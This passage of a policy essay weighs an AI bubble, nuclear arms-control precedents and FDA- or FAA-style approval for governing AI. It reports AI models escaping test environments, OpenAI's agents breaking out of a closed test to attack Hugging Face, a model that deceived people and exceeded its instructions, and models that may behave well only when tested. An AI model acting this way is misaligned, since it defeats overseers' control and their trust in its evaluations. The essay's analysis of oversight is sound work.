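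Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, thinks this is happening. He estimates that by 2028 it will have inflated profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, according to *AI goes boom. Or boom?*, a post on the fund manager Roger Montgomery's blog. Burry had bet heavily against Nvidia and another AI company when he said this, so he stood to gain if other investors believed him. His claim can be tested because owners rent out older chips, and the rents show what those chips are still worth. Burry is right about an owner if its four-year-old chips earn far less than it assumed in its accounts.

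A bust would still leave some useful things. Buildings, land and connections to the power grid last much longer than chips, and grid connections are hard to get. Cheap second-hand chips would help universities and small companies for a few years. The models don't wear out, although newer ones may make them obsolete. But this is less than the railways left, and AI investors' losses may not leave the public with anything that lasts fifty years.

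### What a crash would say about the technology

Haver Analytics observes that railways, electricity, telecoms and the internet all arrived with investment booms that destroyed a lot of capital, and that the presence of a bubble "never meant the technology was flawed". The word "never" is too strong, because all four technologies succeeded. American nuclear power, one of Gildea's busts, has done much less well. It still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity, but its backers in the 1960s expected far more. It is safer to conclude that a crash is weak evidence in either direction, because the shares of good and bad technologies both crash.

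A bubble is mainly a fact about investors. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch count a boom and bust as a bubble if it drew in many people who couldn't judge whether prices made sense, or if investors relied on especially foolish arguments. AI could meet either test and still work as a technology. Deutsche Bank similarly says, in Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank*, that the recent fall in AI shares doesn't necessarily mean the technology is slowing down, and that markets may have already priced in much of the expected benefit.

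Some economists think bubbles can be useful. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, starts from the finding that corporate research benefits society much more than it benefits the company paying for it, so companies normally do too little of it. A mania may partly correct this by increasing investment in new technology. Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle*, cite the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several valuable technologies wouldn't have been developed without bubbles. If he is right, the same bubble can cause both investors' losses and large social effects. However, Morck's argument assumes that the extra research does more good than harm to people outside the company, and those who worry about AI doubt this.

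A crash could still slow AI down, because training frontier models is expensive and some developers depend on investors to pay for it. The delay might last several years if lenders lost heavily. But existing models would remain, and large companies with other sources of profit could keep training new ones. Falling share prices therefore shouldn't reassure someone who thinks AI is dangerous.

Customers' behaviour would be better evidence than share prices of whether the technology is failing. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash of 2000 to 2002, while many of the companies that carried it went bankrupt. If AI shares fell by 60 percent but people kept using AI more each month, at prices that covered the cost of running it, AI would resemble the internet in 2002. If people used AI less even as prices fell, that would be evidence that the technology was worth less than its supporters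 had thought.

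## What does the history of nuclear weapons suggest about controlling AI?

People who think AI is dangerous most often cite nuclear weapons as the precedent for controlling it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants.

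Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language studies with recommendations about AI, then following up their references. She sorted the works into four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country.

Her main finding is that the comparison is useful even if AI is not much like a nuclear weapon. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave, and examples of failed policies to avoid. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international body.

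The warnings depend on more similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than this suggests, because a failed plan is a warning for AI only if whatever made it fail is also present today. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in any depth. Her review is therefore a good guide to the lessons people have drawn, but it can't show how many of them are right.

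### Secrecy before and during the war

*Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Katja Grace's case study for the AI risk research institute MIRI, examines whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing the bomb and acting in time to reduce the danger. In 1939 he asked physicists to stop publishing on fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. That spring, German scientists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb.

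Szilard did better in 1940, when he and Enrico Fermi held back their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German team tested graphite that wasn't pure enough, concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Nobody knows whether publishing the finding would have corrected their mistake.

According to Hatz, Grace concludes that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success. His campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others could use their work. But the lack of publications also tipped off Soviet physicists.

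*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) discusses a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, which argues that Szilard and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco accepts that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved, but isn't fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. AI researchers may have more leverage than Szilard did because their employers compete to hire them, whereas the army could manage without Szilard by 1945.

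Secrecy was much tighter at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but it failed there too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. According to Hatz, Ord (2022) concludes from such leaks that if a developer counts on secrecy to protect its lead and puts off safety work until just before it has very powerful AI, rivals will be close behind and it will have little time left for that work.

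The Soviet Union still needed four years to test its copy of the American bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that stole AI training methods but lacked chips would face a similar delay, while one that stole a finished model would face almost none. Leaks could therefore matter more for AI than for the bomb. Ord recommends treating the bomb's story as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and doesn't expect history to repeat itself exactly.

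### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many people wanted no nation to control the bomb. Within days Freda Kirchwey, editor of The Nation, called for a world body to control it, according to the magazine's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. In 1946 an American government committee proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added terms that no country could veto the punishment of a violator and that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, and the Security Council never approved the plan.

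Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes their conclusion that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, though that support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also think secrecy can do harm and technical experts need to be politically savvy. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

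The advice is sensible, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he might have refused any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, however fair its terms. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves point out that it is hard to learn from a single case.

AI has also had no shock like the one that made such plans thinkable. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval relays in Russian, discusses recent incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and onto the internet. It argues that these incidents are too far from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to create lasting political pressure.

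### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required much less than Baruch had proposed. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to build any, accepted IAEA inspections, and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, but only nine have it today.

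This record has inspired proposals for controlling AI. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has suggested allowing only states with adequate domestic regulation to hold powerful chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use, and provide a way to share its benefits.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that admirers give the treaty too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because of American pressure and promises of protection. Cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it regardless. China and France, two of the five states the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, joined only in 1992.

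The essay is right that the difference between nine nuclear states and the 25 Kennedy mentioned doesn't measure what the treaty achieved, because his number was a warning and not a careful forecast. But the treaty and the pressure probably worked together. A superpower can more easily pressure an ally that has signed a promise, and it can use inspections to learn when to start. The record suggests that an AI treaty would depend on powerful states being willing to enforce it. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China don't yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

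The essay casts equal doubt on the common view that hotlines, treaties and careful deterrence have prevented nuclear war for 81 years. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

Simple arithmetic supports the essay's doubts. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the 81st power, or about 44 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be about 19 percent. So the record is consistent with a very safe system, but also with one that is more likely than not to fail within a lifetime. A government that copied the system for AI couldn't tell from this record how safe it was.

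### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The IAEA checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its method resembles a shop's stocktaking. Each plant reports what it holds and what moves in or out, and inspectors check the reports against their own measurements. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

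If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 420 and has 77 left, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That would be alarming if the measurements were accurate to within half a kilogram, but not if they could be off by five. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

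This method works less well at large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1 percent, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

The method's second limit is that it covers only the material a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The agency responded by asking states for access to more places, and its inspectors now take swabs that can reveal undeclared work.

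The international system for controlling nuclear weapons detected a violation by North Korea but failed to stop it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't match that account. The agency reported the problem to the UN Security Council, which is all it can do when a state refuses to cooperate. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

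An "IAEA for AI" would have the same weakness, and Hatz finds that most researchers who discuss the idea stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and AI may change faster than an agency can respond. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the approach is misconceived because AI is a general-purpose technology. This objection is stronger against controls on everyone who uses AI than against controls on the few companies that train the largest models, because those companies need something inspectors can count.

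### What would inspectors count for AI?

Most proposals would count compute. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use chips to control AI in a way they can't use data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also list limits to the comparison with uranium. The table lists the main points of comparison.

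| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | A few states, in costly plants | A few companies, in costly plants |
| How inspectors find them | They give off radiation | Chips don't, though large data centres use a lot of power |
| How inspectors count them | By weighing and sampling, with some error | One at a time, by serial number |
| The amount that matters | Fairly stable for decades | Falls as chips and methods improve |
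| What it takes to copy the finished product | Fresh material for every bomb | A file transfer |
| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity, medicine and research | Almost every industry |

An AI agency would need its own significant quantity. One candidate is the number of chips that could finish a training run of a given size in, say, 90 days:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

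Some American rules single out models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would take roughly 32,000 leading chips from 2023, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A building that held them all would be hard for inspectors to miss.

But suppose that every year better methods halve the computing needed for the same result. After five years about 1,000 of the same chips would be enough, and newer chips would lower the number further. Thousands of ordinary businesses might own that many. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen like that. An AI agency would have to choose between watching more and more places and watching only the most advanced models of the day. The second option is more practical, but it would mean giving up control of today's dangerous abilities a few years later.

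Many researchers doubt that verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would work for AI. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. According to Hatz, Baker studied successes and failures in nuclear arms control and concluded that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. In his view, this would require inspectors to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and governments to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

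Arms control does offer encouraging cases. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to destroy one type of missile but could keep another that looked very similar in its canister. One carried three warheads and the other carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors. Hickey, another of the researchers Hatz covers, concludes from this treaty that engineers should make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to distinguish. That will be difficult, because the same chips can train a system that designs weapons or one that translates text. An inspector might have to examine what the chips are computing, which companies and armies would regard as their most valuable secret.

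Jeffrey Ding found a similar obstacle in the history of American cooperation with other nuclear powers on safety. Countries can share simple safety ideas fairly easily, but complex safety technologies require their engineers to work closely together, which risks revealing how each side's weapons work. If AI safety methods depend on the details of a model, rivals may refuse to share them even when both would benefit.

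The most serious gap in chip controls is that a trained model's weights can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a few hard drives and, unlike a finished bomb, can be sent over the internet. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, other people can run and modify the model without repeating the training, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

Controlling chips would still limit how many copies of a model someone could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together. It would do little to stop someone from using a single copy to learn how to make a pathogen. So Baker's argument is persuasive for an agreement on who may train the next large model, but it doesn't extend to models that are already out of their developers' control.

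Some researchers prefer other international bodies as models, or want to combine parts of several. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pools its members' money to build machines that none of them would build alone. An AI version could give smaller countries access to frontier research, though CERN's members share their results freely because those results have little military value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments and has no power to regulate. A similar panel would suit disputes about what AI can do, but the IPCC takes years to produce each report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits how well national authorities apply them. Countries take ICAO seriously partly because other countries can refuse to let their airlines land. An AI version would need a similar penalty, such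 as losing access to chips or markets. None of these three bodies could inspect a country that had decided to cheat.

### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

Another group of proposals relies on deterrence rather than inspections. Under mutual assured destruction, two countries each have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike by the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that the near-certainty of devastating retaliation then deters both from attacking.

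*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out an AI version of mutual assured destruction called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres.

The two ideas work differently. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what the project would achieve. Let q be the chance that the project would lead to dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the rival's loss if it succeeded, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when:

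q × s × L > C

If L is 100, C is 10 and s is one half (all invented figures), the rival should act once it thinks q is above 0.2. If it acts when q is 0.3, there is a 70 percent chance that it has attacked a project that would never have led to dominance. If the project's owner spreads out or buries its data centres so that s falls to 0.1, sabotage isn't worthwhile at any q, and the deterrent disappears. The owner therefore has a strong reason to hide and harden its sites, which would also make inspection more difficult.

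Supporters of MAIM can answer some of this. Frontier data centres are too large to hide easily, spies can report on progress inside companies, and a state could quietly slow a training run long before considering bombing. States would also be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if no one had proposed MAIM, so discussing the limits openly may be safer. These are good reasons to expect some sabotage, but they don't show that the result would be stable.

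Israel's airstrikes on nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are a closer precedent than the Cold War stand-off. The *Foreign Affairs* essay treats both as cases in which force ended a nuclear programme. That seems true of Syria, but after the 1981 strike Iraq expanded its programme and moved it to secret sites. Inspectors found it in 1991. Sabotage can stop a project for good or push it into secrecy, and two cases can't show which is more likely for AI.

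Other researchers would use deterrence to protect AI projects. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggest that credible threats of retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. But such threats raise C in the formula and so weaken MAIM. Nuclear strategists could treat the power to retaliate and to deter as nearly the same thing, but with AI, a threat to retaliate can protect a country's bid for dominance as well as its ordinary data centres.

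In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth finds the Cold War's calmer metaphors too optimistic for AI. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and may crash even though neither wants to. He adds that Cold War theory assumed human players who wanted to survive, and that AI models might become players themselves. The threat of sabotage could deter a government from starting a project, but it couldn't deter an AI system already out of the government's control.

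### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race" (AGI is AI that matches people at most mental work). In November 2025 a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission and compared the task with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

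The Manhattan Project shows that a determined government can turn a recent discovery into a working weapon in about three years. It is weaker evidence that such projects usually succeed, since Germany and Japan also looked into building a bomb and neither built one. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew what they were trying to make and could test whether it exploded, but people who want a similar project for AI don't agree on what would count as finishing.

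Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the most important difference is that the American government started the bomb project and ran all of it. Companies lead in AI, and they don't lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion at today's prices, while the four largest technology companies planned to spend about twenty times that in 2026 alone. A government project could still add security or bring rival companies together, but these are reasons for more control over AI, and the commission was asking for faster development.

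The race turned out to rest on a mistake. Szilard feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project (Physics World, *Leo Szilard*). In 1942 the German army decided against a full-scale effort. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that there was no German bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for that reason. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.

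The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, and nobody could safely assume that Germany would give up. The mistake was continuing a large project after the original reason for it had disappeared. Today's AI competitors know much more about each other than the Allies knew about Germany, because rival companies sell their models to the public. But they could make the same mistake about a rival's secret work. A government that funds an AI race could decide in advance what evidence about its rival would make it slow down.

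A race can be dangerous even when the competitors are well informed. Using a mathematical model of a technology race, included in Hatz's review, Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. They also found that investing in safety can sometimes increase the total risk, because developers feel able to release less mature systems sooner.

### Who decides when to release a model?

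The debate over the nuclear comparison intensified in September 2026. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts parts of the comparison. She sees a similarity between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove one, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives answer mainly to investors, so Gibbons wants regulation that covers every AI company.

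She also borrows the military idea of "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies make money by spreading their product widely, which conflicts with this goal. She cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked another company to get information for their task. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, though she doubts this is possible.

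The *Foreign Affairs* essay emphasizes the differences more. In a line that Gibbons quotes, it says that "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. This is truer when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall them. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, it can still withdraw the model or block a customer. Surety is therefore a realistic standard for models whose weights stay private, at least while the company's security holds, but an impossible one for models whose weights are published.

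Taking the comparison too literally is risky. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments. A government that thinks only about extinction might neglect ordinary fraud and hacking, or decide that any measure is justified if it helps the country develop the technology first.

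LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The order of events supports them. A 1946 law put the United States' nuclear programme under a civilian commission, 24 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. But the law also stopped American scientists from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

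## Could AI be approved before release, as drugs and aircraft are?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, wants developers to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do. He says satisfying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) costs about a billion dollars per drug, and that AI should face at least this much scrutiny, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report. Other proposals are modeled on aircraft certification.

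Drug and aircraft approval both depend on conditions that AI only partly meets. Approval could work for AI products that do one specific job, and a regulator could check frontier models for a few specified dangers. But nobody yet knows how to certify that a general-purpose model is safe.

### How the FDA approves a drug

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, received federal money in 1902 to test preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers. He came to think that manufacturers should have to prove their products safe. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 didn't require that, and officials could act against a drug only once it was on sale.

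In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, recounts that more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

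The 1938 law still let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. When an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time, required its explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

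Today a company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then runs three phases of human trials. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In Phase III, they typically compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

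Before a trial begins, the company states its endpoint, such as how many patients are alive after a year. Otherwise it could search the results for anything that happened to improve. The FDA sometimes accepts a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, along with the wording of its label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company can't advertise those uses. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, and it can demand more studies or take the drug off the market.

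The FDA's power is weaker after it approves a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

After a 1962 law required proof that drugs work, the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market under the old law and judged roughly 30 percent of them ineffective. Patients hadn't noticed because people often recover anyway, so a single patient can't tell whether the drug was responsible.

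### How engineers argue that an aircraft is safe enough

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a "type certificate". The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply, adding special ones for unusual features. They then agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground tests or flight tests. Once the FAA certifies the design, the manufacturer can build many copies. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner to fix it.

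FAA guidance for large airliners says that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The figure of a billion came from accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so to keep that rate from rising, each could happen at most once per billion hours.

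Nobody can test this directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead build an argument from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if its backup fails in the same hour:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

This is ten times better than the target, but only if the two computers fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared power supply, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten times worse than the target. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the engineers have searched for shared causes.

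*Certified Safe* calls this process remarkably successful, noting in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. In January 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people. The 2024 figure left out two crashes abroad of an American aircraft model that the FAA had certified.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an airliner that first flew in 1967. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that compensated by pushing the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When the sensor in use gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346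 people in total.

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it didn't class the failure as catastrophic in normal flight. That classification made a design with one sensor acceptable. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

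The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a congressional investigation later published, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers' employees, so delegation doesn't always fail. The 737 MAX shows how it can fail when those employees are under commercial pressure and the regulator doesn't know about a late design change. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees could act on its behalf.

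An AI regulator would face strong pressure to delegate testing to developers. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the developers. If a regulator has to rely on developers, it should at least choose some of the tests itself and see the version the company actually releases.

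### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. They argue that it also needs a product the regulator can identify, risks the regulator can measure, and a way to detect companies that skip the process. It helps that drugs and aircraft each have a defined use, a measurable endpoint and a fairly stable design, and that a regulator can keep them off the market.

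A frontier model has no defined use. Someone can ask the same model to write a poem, diagnose a rash or break into a computer. The Rockefeller Foundation objects that the phrase "an FDA for AI" hides this, because AI is neither one industry nor a particular set of products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that approval works much better for applications than for the "base" models underneath them. A regulator can check whether a tool for reading X-rays finds tumours, but it can't list everything that might go wrong with a model that has so many uses.

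The FDA already regulates AI medical devices, but it is having difficulty with generative ones. FDA staff noted in an August 2026 discussion paper that a generative device can give different answers to similar questions and that the limits of its intended use may be unclear. Testing every possible input isn't practical. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. A developer would first test the device's knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirm that it works under real or realistic conditions.

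This is a promising answer to the problem of general use, since medical boards license doctors without testing them on every disease. But examiners know roughly what a passing score implies about a person. An AI model can pass a hard exam and then make a mistake no doctor would make, so approval would have to depend more on the second stage than it does for doctors.

A regulator could also look for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, instead of evaluating an AI for a defined use. That makes the task manageable, but the regulator will miss dangers it didn't think of. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

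Endpoints are the weakest part of the comparison. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that test questions leak into training data and that developers manipulate leaderboards. In their simulation, where AI models played companies, funders and a regulator, keeping test questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but widened the gap on a few. A simulation can't show how often the gap would widen in reality, but it is a reason to doubt that keeping questions private would be enough to fix AI testing.

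A harder problem is that a model may behave well because it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might encourage this in advanced models. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a pass. Sky News Arabia reported that OpenAI postponed a model this autumn after tests showed that it tended to deceive people and exceed its instructions.

Sample size also limits what a test can show. If a test finds no failures in n independent tries, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure can't rule out a rate of about one in 1,000, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

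AI developers can run far more tests. After a million prompts without a dangerous answer, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about three in a million. At that rate, 800 million people sending ten prompts a week each would get 24,000 dangerous answers a week. The calculation also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Patients don't usually try to make a drug harm them, but some AI users will search for failures the testers missed.

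The aviation method doesn't fill this gap. Engineers can calculate the risk of a double failure because they know how often each part fails and can look for shared causes, but developers have no such failure rates for a model's judgement. If a second copy of a model is used to check the first, both may also make the same mistake, just as a computer and its backup can fail together if they share a power supply.

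AI products also change more than drugs do. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, and a customer can adjust it or connect it to new tools. Regulators have ways to handle this. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get advance approval for a specified plan of changes, and the FAA reviews changes to a certified design. But the 737 MAX was such a change, and it shows the risk of letting the manufacturer decide which changes are important.

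A regulator can keep a model off the market only while its weights stay private. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days this summer. Before letting a company publish a model's weights, a regulator would have to test what the model could do after hostile users had removed its safeguards.

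Even a perfect check at release would come too late to prevent some harms. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model. The attack on Hugging Face in July happened during testing, before any approval for release would have applied.

### Proposals for AI approval

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. *Certified Safe* proposes a way to do this, modelled on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to show that the model met them. A certificate would then set out how the developer could deploy the model and what it must keep monitoring. This process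 would address dangers that arise before release, though *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for each one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) also draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute recommends borrowing particular FDA practices but takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. In *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, Goodman expects AI law to borrow from many precedents without committing to any one. Combining precedents makes sense because an X-ray tool and the model inside it fail in different ways.

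AI Now Institute's best argument is that requiring approval produces knowledge about the product. Drug companies learned much more about how their drugs worked once they needed evidence to sell them. AI developers might likewise put more effort into understanding their models if their revenue depended on it. Approval could have this benefit even if the regulator sometimes made the wrong decision.

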